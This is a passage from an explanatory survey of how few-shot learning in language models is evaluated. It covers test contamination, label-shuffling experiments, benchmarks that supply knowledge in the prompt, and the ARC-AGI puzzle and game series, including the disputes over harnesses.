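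Other researchers have tried to suppress memorised answers while the model is writing. Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, trained a Llama 2 model on half of GSM8K's test questions and applied several such methods. One of them, LNE-blocking, brought the average score to within 2.4 points of an uncontaminated model's. But the averages were close mostly because the method made some questions too hard and left others too easy, and these errors cancelled out. When Hou and colleagues compared the chance of a correct answer question by question, giving equal weight to each level of difficulty, the average error was 29 points, against 33 with no correction. When the leaked questions had been reworded, LNE-blocking did worse than no correction on all three models tested. Their own method did best, but its error on the original questions was still 19 points.

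### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, recommend fine-tuning every model on the same large set of task examples before comparing them, rather than trying to prevent earlier training on the task. They assume that nobody can reliably detect or prevent such training, and they don't regard it as misconduct. They liken their approach to altitude training, which the organisers did not ban after the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City and which athletes everywhere took up.

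They tested 56 base models, meaning models that had not yet been fine-tuned to follow instructions or hold conversations. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers had begun around then to report practices such as adding instruction data to the main training text. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

*A* = α × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*

*A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the computation used to train it, *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, and *c* is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. *N* is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage for the same amount of computation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated this advantage at 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. Every prompt contained five examples, so these were few-shot scores in the usual sense.

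They then fine-tuned all the models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to a statistically insignificant 0.5 points on both benchmarks. Models trained with more computation still scored higher, so the fine-tuning had not made all the models equally good.

Two further experiments suggest that the newer models had benefited more from practice than from remembering test questions. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned only the older models, these just about caught up with the newer ones. The researchers also varied the question format on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. The newer models had no significant advantage when each possible answer was scored by the probability the model assigned to it as a continuation of the question, but they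 were clearly ahead when the prompt listed the same answers as options to choose from. They had apparently become better at multiple-choice tests in general.

Equal practice also changed the rankings. On GSM8K, the average model moved 7.7 places among the 56, and one moved 21. On MMLU, the average was 4.8 places and the maximum 16. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well the rankings on two benchmarks agreed, where 1 means the orders are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated. Equal practice raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that agreement between two benchmarks on which of two models was better rose from about 76% of the time to about 88%.

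Giving every model equal practice through fine-tuning is almost the opposite of the few-shot requirement, which tries to forbid practice. Equal practice is easier to enforce, because the evaluator controls the fine-tuning and does not need to know what was in the original training data. It is also a good way to choose which model to adapt for a job. However, it measures performance after hundreds of thousands of examples, and a model could come first on that measure while learning very little from five. The evaluator also needs enough examples of the task and access to the model's weights or a fine-tuning service. A developer with a large private collection of such examples could keep an advantage.

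The choice of practice material also matters. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, varied by over 16% with the source. Their alternative uses reinforcement learning to train the model first on only one labelled example, and then on the test questions without their answers, rewarding responses that match the majority of its own attempts.

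Before this practice, versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that developers had fine-tuned for reasoning scored 27 points higher than the original on average. Afterwards the gap almost disappeared, although a version trained on the output of a stronger model kept its lead. Scores were nearly the same on test questions left out of the practice, so the models had not just fitted the questions they practised on. Wang and Heckel's method technically meets the few-shot requirement because it uses a single labelled example, but it cannot show whether the practice taught the model a skill or brought back one it had learned in training.

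### New questions of a familiar kind

Even proof that every test question was new would not show that a model can do more than the kind of problem it has practised. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on the training problems of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and another copy on its test problems. Both copies learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. The researchers then calculated what they call the oracle performance gap:

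gap = (score after training on the test − score after training on other problems) / score after training on the test

The model solved 68.8% of the test problems before training and 74.0% after training on either the test or other problems, so having seen the test brought practically no benefit. When the model was trained to imitate written solutions instead, it scored 64.2% after training on the test and 42.0% after training on other problems.

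Chen and colleagues conclude that the training and test problems are too alike for a good score on unseen problems to be a useful sign of generalisation. Another possible explanation for the zero gap is that this kind of reinforcement learning memorises little, in which case the gap reflects the training method more than the benchmark. Their other experiments are more informative because they changed the problems.

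In one, they trained a model on 2,000 similar problems and tested it on five groups of problems that were progressively less similar in meaning. Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score by 7.25 points on the closest group and lowered it by 2.5 points on the most distant. Each group had only 80 problems, so that loss is about two problems. The steady decline in the effect of training from one group to the next is better evidence than the loss.

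In the other, they replaced a familiar mathematical rule with an invented one, such as a different order of operations, and stated the new rule in the problem. The model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2%. In one example they examined, the model ignored the new rule and applied the usual one. Unusual rules also make problems harder, so recitation of what the model had learned may not explain the whole drop, and larger models might cope better. An evaluator can still use this approach by choosing questions that practice on the usual problems would not prepare a model for, instead of relying on new wording or numbers.

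## Checking that the model learns from the examples

The examples in a few-shot prompt can raise a score in two ways, which *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify a familiar task, then applies a skill it already has from training. In task learning, it works out from the examples how questions and answers correspond.

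Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews, two labelled "positive" and two "negative". A model that was trained on thousands of labelled reviews only has to recognise the task to label a new review. If the labels are "foo" and "bar" instead, the model must use the examples to work out which label goes with which kind of review.

Only task learning supports the few-shot requirement, since task recognition leaves the problem of task contamination unsolved. An evaluator can look for task learning without seeing the training data. Pan and colleagues describe pure task recognition with an equation:

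*p*(answer | question, example pairs) = *p*(answer | question, example inputs, example labels)

The left-hand probability is conditioned on each input paired with its label, and the right-hand one on the same inputs and labels as two separate lists. If the two probabilities are equal, the pairing adds nothing, and an evaluator could shuffle the labels without changing the score.

### Experiments with wrong and meaningless labels

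In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) compared prompts whose examples had correct labels with prompts whose labels were chosen at random from the possible answers. They tested six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions, with 16 examples in each prompt. Random labels lowered scores by only 2.6 points on average in classification and 1.7 points in multiple choice, and most models still scored clearly higher with them than with no examples.

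The examples must therefore have helped in some other way. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with unrelated sentences, most of the models they tested lost 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. The models apparently used the examples to identify what kind of text to expect and which answers were possible, which is consistent with task recognition.

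*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) disputes how general the result is. It fits a straight line to accuracy against the share of correct labels on 17 classification datasets. On average, accuracy fell by 0.309 points for each percentage point of labels made wrong. Random labels on a two-answer task are right about half the time, so this slope implies a loss of about 15 points, far more than Min and colleagues' 2.6. The effect varied greatly between tasks. On a hate speech dataset, the difference in accuracy between entirely correct and entirely incorrect labels was as large as 80 points for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters.

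Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring method. Some of Min and colleagues' results used the "channel" method, which calculates the probability of the question given each label instead of the probability of each label given the question. This method makes wrong labels matter less. The models also did little better than guessing, even with correct labels, on most of the tasks where labels hardly mattered. Wrong labels can't lower a model's score if it learned nothing from correct ones, so averaging over such tasks makes labels look less important than they are.

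Model size helps explain whether a model learns from the examples in its prompt. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Jerry Wei and colleagues, 2023) flipped the labels in the prompt, so that every positive review was labelled "negative" and vice versa, but scored answers against the correct labels. On a task with two possible answers, a model that ignores the examples should keep its usual score, while one that follows them should score below 50%.

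When the labels in the examples were flipped, small models hardly changed their answers. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it was usually following the flipped examples. Jerry Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which lowered the accuracy of small models much more than that of large ones. On RTE, the inference task, Google's PaLM scored close to chance with these labels at 8 and 62 billion parameters, but well above chance at 540 billion.

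Further training to follow instructions made PaLM better at learning meaningless labels, with a gain of 9.6 points for the smallest version, but worse at following flipped ones. Even when every label was flipped, the accuracy of the instruction-tuned versions never fell clearly below guessing, whereas ordinary PaLM's fell as low as 31%. Instruction tuning can't always have this effect, because text-davinci-002, which did follow flipped labels, belongs to a family that OpenAI had tuned in a similar way.

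Pan and colleagues combined the two kinds of test. They gave GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models examples from 16 classification datasets with correct labels, random labels, or abstract labels such as numbers. With abstract labels, they removed the task description and reassigned the labels for every test question. The scores with random labels, which measure task recognition, barely changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points with eight examples.

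The scores with abstract labels, which measure task learning, rose with model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones. The rise was smaller on inference tasks, which are harder than sentiment tasks.

Later work suggests that task recognition and task learning are separate processes inside a model. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces them to different attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities compete during training.

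Success with abstract labels shows that a model can learn something from a few examples, but that may be much less than the whole task. A model that learns from the examples that "0" means a negative review may have already learned to judge reviews during training. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that matching patterns to concepts learned earlier could count as an advanced form of task recognition.

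### Label experiments on newer models

The models in those experiments are several generations old. Newer ones can use what is in the examples, at least on some tasks. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 with questions about pictures that contradict what a model has learned to expect. Both models gave the correct answer a much higher probability with 16 examples than with none. On questions about colour, that probability came close to 1. The examples made little difference on ordinary pictures, where the models' expectations were already right.

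*Video models are in-context learners* (2026) reports that two independently developed video generators, Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, also made fewer errors when given more examples. On tasks such as estimating a person's pose, Seedance without examples often did hardly better than a program that does nothing, but it improved sharply with one example. That first example may have helped mostly by showing the model what kind of output the researchers wanted. The further improvement from more examples is better evidence of learning, although both models could already interpret images.

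Papers disagree on how large a model must be to follow flipped labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) concludes that small models cannot do it, but *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models with little more than a billion parameters learned flipped labels on tasks about the content of a given text. The task matters too. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), a model had to judge whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, answering "No" when it does. The model did badly with prompting alone and much better after fine-tuning on the same kind of example.

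Strange labels can also hide a model's ability. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) put a mixture of nonsense labels, such as "foo", "vex" and "orb", into the examples. When the right answer was "dog", all four models tested gave it a probability below 0.2%, and put 42–67% on the nonsense words. Measurements of the models' internal activity showed the right answer forming in the middle layers before later layers replaced it. The models had about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, if a model's score collapses when the labels are wrong, it may be copying the labels it was shown, so an evaluator should compare the result with its score without examples.

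### Few-shot prompts for reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, have changed what a few-shot score means. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes one of the first widely available reasoning models, reports that few-shot prompts lowered the model's scores. *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models* (2025) therefore recommends leaving out examples on complex tasks.

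Other reasoning models show the same effect. *From Harm to Help* (2025) tested five of them, with up to 32 billion parameters, on a mathematics competition and a set of difficult science questions. The models did worse when given full worked solutions to related problems than when given no examples. Two of the models had been trained on solutions in the same style, so an unfamiliar style cannot be the whole explanation. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* found that choosing more relevant examples, or changing their number, rarely helped strong models.

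Examples cannot raise a model's score if it already scores 100% without them, as reasoning models did on *Absurd World* (2026), a set of puzzles about ordinary situations with altered rules. Examples also lowered the scores of weaker models.

Examples can lower a model's score through their content or by making the prompt longer. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) separated these effects in Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model. The model scored 58.3% on a classification task without examples and 55.9% with them. When the examples stayed in the prompt but the model was blocked from using them for its answer, the score rose to 59.3%, so the content of the examples caused the drop. The differences are small, and only one compressed model was tested.

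Reasoning models can still benefit from examples that contain information they could not work out for themselves. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 predicted how many stars, from one to five, customers had given with their Amazon reviews. Its accuracy was 76.77% without examples and 91.29% with 30. A model cannot deduce exactly where customers draw the line between four stars and five, however well it reasons, and the examples presumably helped with that.

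Evaluators now run many benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, without examples. For these, the few-shot requirement works best as an upper limit on the number of examples, and evaluators have no reason to include examples if a model does worse with them. A model that succeeds without examples can do the task after reading the instructions, but this isn't evidence that it learns quickly. A developer who claims that a model learns quickly needs to show it on a task the model cannot do without examples.

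### Testing with no examples, correct examples and wrong ones

An evaluator can check for such learning with three conditions:

1. Write one set of instructions that explains the task and lists the possible answers. Use it in every condition, so that the examples are not the only source for the answer format.
2. Score the model with no examples.
3. Score it with correctly labelled examples.
4. Score it with the same examples after shuffling their labels at random. Flipping them consistently would test something else, because the model could learn the flipped rule.
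5. Repeat the last two steps with several draws of examples, and with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 examples. Plot the score against the number of examples for both kinds of label.

Two invented cases show how to read the results. Each uses 500 questions with four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%.

| | No examples | Correct labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 72% | 71% |
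| Second model | 25% | 65% | 27% |

The first model could already do the task. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the differences could easily be chance. A plot of the scores would be nearly flat for both kinds of label. A developer could truthfully report "72% with 16 examples", but this result does not show few-shot learning, because the examples contributed almost nothing. The 70% score may still reflect a useful ability, but the developer should report it as a score without examples.

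The second model scored at chance until it was given correctly labelled examples. With shuffled labels, it saw the same inputs, answers and format, but its score stayed at about 25%. The 40-point improvement therefore depended on the correct pairing of inputs and labels. If the score also rises steadily with the number of correct examples, the model is probably combining information from several of them. A jump after the first example with no further gain would better fit task recognition or a model that only needed to see the format.

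*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* offers a single figure for comparing such results, the ground-truth label effect ratio:

ratio = (score with correct labels − score with random labels) / (score with correct labels − score with no examples)

For the second model, this ratio is (65 − 27) / (65 − 25) = 0.95, so nearly all the improvement came from the correct labels. For the first, it is (72 − 71) / (72 − 70) = 0.5, but both differences are probably noise, so the ratio is not good evidence of a moderate effect. The evaluator should report the three scores as well, and ignore the ratio when the examples have barely improved the score.

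A large improvement from examples can be misleading if the instructions don't explain the labels. Suppose the task is to sort film reviews into four groups named only A, B, C and D. A model that has practised on thousands of film reviews would do much better with examples just by finding out what the letters mean. To rule this out, the instructions must explain every label, even when the model is tested without examples. If the model still guesses without examples and improves with correct ones, it has learned more than the names of the groups.

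A model that does better with examples than with instructions alone may still be recovering a skill from training that the instructions failed to bring out. A drop in its score when the examples' labels are shuffled reduces this doubt but doesn't remove it, because the shuffled labels might confuse a model that would otherwise have recognised the task. The evidence is strongest when the evaluator has invented the rule that connects inputs and answers, because the model cannot have learned that rule in training.

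### Tests that supply the knowledge in the prompt

Some benchmarks extend this idea beyond a handful of labelled examples by putting unfamiliar knowledge into the prompt and asking questions that the model can answer only by using it.

Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB) asks a model to translate between English and Kalamang, a language that hardly appears on the web. *Cartridges* (2025) describes the materials given to the model as text from a grammar book, a word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences. One version of the book text has about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and another about 100,000. The prompt is as long as a short novel, so this is few-shot learning only in a loose sense, but a person learning the language would need such a book too.

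MTOB depends on the language staying obscure. The grammar book is on the internet, so a developer could train a model on it by accident. An evaluator should therefore first measure how well the model translates without it. *SIEVE* (2026) leaves out sample questions to keep them from leaking. Both *SIEVE* and *Cartridges* use MTOB to test ways of storing a long text in a model or in a compact form, so their results do not rank the leading models.

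*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of material. Experts wrote its 500 sets of material and the 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Some of the material is fictional, such as the laws and past cases of an invented country. Some alters real facts or definitions, so a model that relies on its memory will answer incorrectly. The rest comes from specialised or very recent sources, which gives weaker protection because a later model may have trained on them. Without the material, one model solved less than 1% of the tasks.

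Even with everything they needed in the prompt, ten leading models solved only 17.2% of the tasks on average:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% |
| o3 | 17.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% |

Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores from February 2026 probably understate what AI can do now. The scores also make the models look worse than they are, because a model must meet all of a task's yes-or-no criteria, of which there are 16.6 on average. If a model met each criterion independently with a probability of 92%, it would solve 0.92<sup>16.6</sup> ≈ 25% of the tasks. This is a rough illustration, since real errors tend to occur together, but a model that scores 23.7% could still be getting most of the details right.

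Some failures also have little to do with learning. About 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers contained a formatting error, though many of these had other faults too. The model ignored something in the material in 55% of the failures and misapplied something in 62%. More reasoning raised GPT-5.1's score slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

The low scores do not seem to come from impossible criteria. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or the material, and found only 0.4% that a model could not have derived from them. Most of the rest were too short to judge. It also tested twelve existing methods for helping models use such material, but they did little better than putting all the material in the prompt.

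Most CL-bench tasks give the model rules to apply. In the tasks closest to few-shot learning, the model must discover the rules from experimental data or a simulation, and the ten models solved only about 12% of these. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found a similar weakness using an invented space. The models had to work out the space's layout from a random walk through it, then use that layout to infer a rule from a few examples. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not fully solve the task, although many of the leading models did much better than openly available ones. ARC puzzles also require a system to infer a rule from a few examples, but they give it far less to read.

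Another kind of test measures improvement over a series of tasks. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* has 301 tasks in six such series, and reports each system's average reward and average gain separately. GPT-5.4, with its earlier work kept in the prompt, had a reward of 0.189 and a gain of 0.189. Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the programming tool Claude Code, had a reward of 0.185 and a gain of 0.241. A ranking by reward alone would put GPT-5.4 ahead, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved more.

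## Testing with puzzles made to be new: the ARC-AGI series

An evaluator can try to make earlier practice useless by giving every test question its own rule. François Chollet did this in 2019 with a set of visual puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, meant to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), which Chollet later co-founded, released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and a set of games, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It also runs yearly competitions whose large cash prizes give people a good reason to look for shortcuts. The series is probably the longest trial of a few-shot test designed to resist preparation.

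### How a puzzle works

Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids and a new grid without a partner. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to the new grid. People see colours, while language models usually receive a number for each colour. In this invented puzzle, which is much easier than the real ones, 0 is an empty cell:

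```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
0 3 0    0 0 0     4 0 0    0 0 0     0 5 0    ? ? ?
0 0 0 -> 0 0 0     0 0 1 -> 4 0 0     0 0 6 -> ? ? ?
2 0 0    2 3 0     4 0 0    4 0 1     0 7 0    ? ? ?
```

In the first example, the 3 moves down two rows and the 2 stays where it is. The second example rules out the guess that anything in the top row moves down by two, because the upper 4 moves only one row and stops on top of the other 4. Both examples fit the rule that coloured cells fall until they land on something. In the test grid, the 6 therefore falls to the bottom row, while the 5 falls one row and lands on the 7.

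Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, ten colours and typically three examples, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025*. The test-taker gets two attempts at each test grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the rules use only ideas that children normally acquire before age four, such as what an object is and how to count. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about five minutes to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

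ARC Prize keeps some of the puzzles secret. Anyone can download the public ones to learn the format. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tests commercial models on a semi-private set of 120 puzzles. It has to send these to the developers' servers, so they could leak into later training data. Another 120 puzzles are fully private. ARC Prize uses them for the final scoring of competition entries, which run without internet access.

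ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task. The cost lets readers tell a system that finds the rule quickly from one that tries huge numbers of rules until one fits the examples. In June 2024, for instance, Ryan Greenblatt had a language model write and refine thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, this approach scored 43.0% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 and cost $40,000.

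### Scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Language models made almost no progress on ARC-AGI-1 for four years, although they improved greatly on most other benchmarks. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% within a computing budget of $10,000, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, and it later released a different version from the one tested.

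| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| December 2024 | o3 (early version) | 75.7–87.5% | – |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | – | 31% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | – | 54% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 96.0% | 84.6% |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen's competition entry | – | 91.25% |

The last score is from the fully private set. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85%, the threshold for the competition's grand prize. The winning score a year earlier was 24%.

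Competition entries are built for these puzzles, so their scores can't be interpreted in the same way as a general model's. The 2024 and 2025 winners also relied on test-time training, so their results are not evidence of in-context learning.

Two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved. The benchmark is 100% solvable by humans in that sense, as ARC Prize describes it, but a typical person would not solve every puzzle.

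### Knowledge-dependent overfitting

Chollet and colleagues argue that reasoning models have overfitted to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in a new way, which they call knowledge-dependent overfitting. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises particular puzzles, and a private test set is a good defence against that. The new kind can happen when the public and private puzzles are much alike. A model can then be trained on so many puzzles like the public ones that even an unseen private puzzle, with its own rule, is similar to those in its training data.

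The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could bring this about. The developer asks a model to invent more puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, the model may have practised most of the rules that a puzzle-writer is likely to think of. It would still see only three examples in the test, but the training would be task contamination on a very large scale.

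The evidence comes from ARC Prize's test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. Yet in its reasoning, the model wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called the number 6 magenta, the colours that ARC-AGI puzzles use for those numbers. Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data contained plenty of ARC material. They could not tell whether Google had included it deliberately or measure how much it had raised the score.

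The other reading is that a model can know the format without knowing the answers. ARC Prize published the training puzzles so that developers could prepare with them, and a model could also have picked up the colours from web pages about the puzzles, but it still had to find the rule of each secret puzzle. Models that answer without reasoning at length were trained on much the same web pages, yet the paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the latest ones still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, so familiarity with the puzzles was evidently not enough for them.

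The colour names are good evidence that the model had met ARC puzzles before, but it could have learned them from a few web pages or from practising on a million puzzles. Only heavy practice would undermine the score. There is some reason to think such practice works, because the team that won the 2025 competition made heavy use of artificially generated puzzles. To find out whether practice raised the model's score, researchers would need to compare its results on familiar puzzles with its results on equally difficult puzzles of an unfamiliar kind.

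Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, a month after Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The new test also required exploration, planning and a long memory, so the lower score may not be due to overfitting to the old puzzles.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and has to find out by experiment over a series of levels. The first level is easy, and later levels gradually combine more rules. The games contain no letters, numbers or cultural symbols, such as green for "go".

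The designers also tried to make the games different from one another. They checked whether one program could solve two games in at most half the length of two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. To limit lucky wins, they required that random play beat a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, with some exceptions for the first level.

Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private, and these are harder than the public games and have different rules. The differences are a direct response to knowledge-dependent overfitting, since they should make practising on the public games less useful.

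The score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people playing for the first time:

level score = (*h* / *a*)², up to a maximum of 115%

Here *a* is the number of actions the system took, and *h* is the median for the people who completed the level. If people needed 10 actions and the system needed 20, it scores 25%; if it needed 100, it scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the last has five times the weight of the first. A system that completes only the first three can score at most (1 + 2 + 3) / 15 = 40% for that game. Reasoning does not count as an action, so a system can think for as long as its budget allows.

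An ordinary person would score below 100%, because *h* leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, and people solved the whole game in only 145 (42%) of them. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

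Squaring also lowers the score for inefficient play. A system that completed every level but took five times as many actions as people would score 4%. The first models to try ARC-AGI-3 scored even lower because they failed to complete most levels.

### What went wrong at first, and what changed

In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 of their attempts at the public games to find out why. The models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. They also mistook new games for ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about matching keys as the arcade game *Breakout*, which wasted actions and lowered its score.

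Some successes were also misleading. Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions under the false assumption that a click teleported its character. That level could be completed despite the error, but the model kept using the same assumption on the second level and never recovered. Scoring several levels of the same game, with more weight on the later ones, helps to expose lucky wins like this.

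Scores then rose quickly. The figures below are for the secret games. The standard harness and the provider adapter are two versions of the software that connects a model to the game.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
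| By October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* examines the first model to score near the top. With the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected efficiency to still separate people from AI even after models could finish the games. GPT-6 Astra kept track of each game in its own compact notation, with short codes for object positions and the order of planned moves.

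The run that scored 99.9% was still expensive, at $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Two kinds of preparation could have contributed to such scores. OpenAI's earlier models had played the semi-private games through the company's servers, and the paper *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges a small risk that such games leak. A developer could also train a model on large numbers of invented games in the same style. ARC Prize counts this as overfitting, but outsiders cannot check for it. ARC Prize regards GPT-6 Astra's result as real progress towards generalisation. It does not claim that the model has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and goals and a narrow format. Its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, should follow in early 2027 and will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

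### Is a harness help or cheating?

A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to a model, stores the model's notes and carries out its moves. It can also contain a lot of human thinking about how to win. As an extreme example, ARC Prize published a harness that replays human players' moves and scores 100% on the public games.

For this reason, ARC Prize at first gave every model no tools and the same short prompt, in which it told the model that it was playing a game and should try to win. It argued that a specially designed harness measures the designer's intelligence. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested these on the other public games. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another, it scored 0% either way. ARC Prize concluded that harnesses do not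 carry over to unseen games. However, neither game was among the researchers' original three, so the Duke harness did carry over to at least one new game.

People who build custom harnesses usually report scores on the public games. In July 2026 the community leaderboard, where most entries are self-reported, listed three scores of 99% or more, while the best official score on the secret games was 30.2%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Whenever a game scored below 80, they ran it again with another model or more reasoning and kept the better result, which raises the score for the same reason as reporting the best of several prompts. The public games are also easier, and harness designers can study them, so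 these scores are not comparable with the official ones.

OpenAI raised a different objection in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of deleting old messages, so the model continued from a summary. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. Neither setting gives the model information about ARC-AGI, and OpenAI uses both in its own products.

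In reply, Chollet distinguished between harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark", which are not allowed, and general settings that every customer can use, which are. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes this reply, along with Chollet's admission that different settings for different companies make comparisons less equal. Chollet considered that acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported. (The claim in the headline compares OpenAI's 38.3% on the public games with Claude Opus 5's 30.2% on the secret ones, so it doesn't establish which model was better.)

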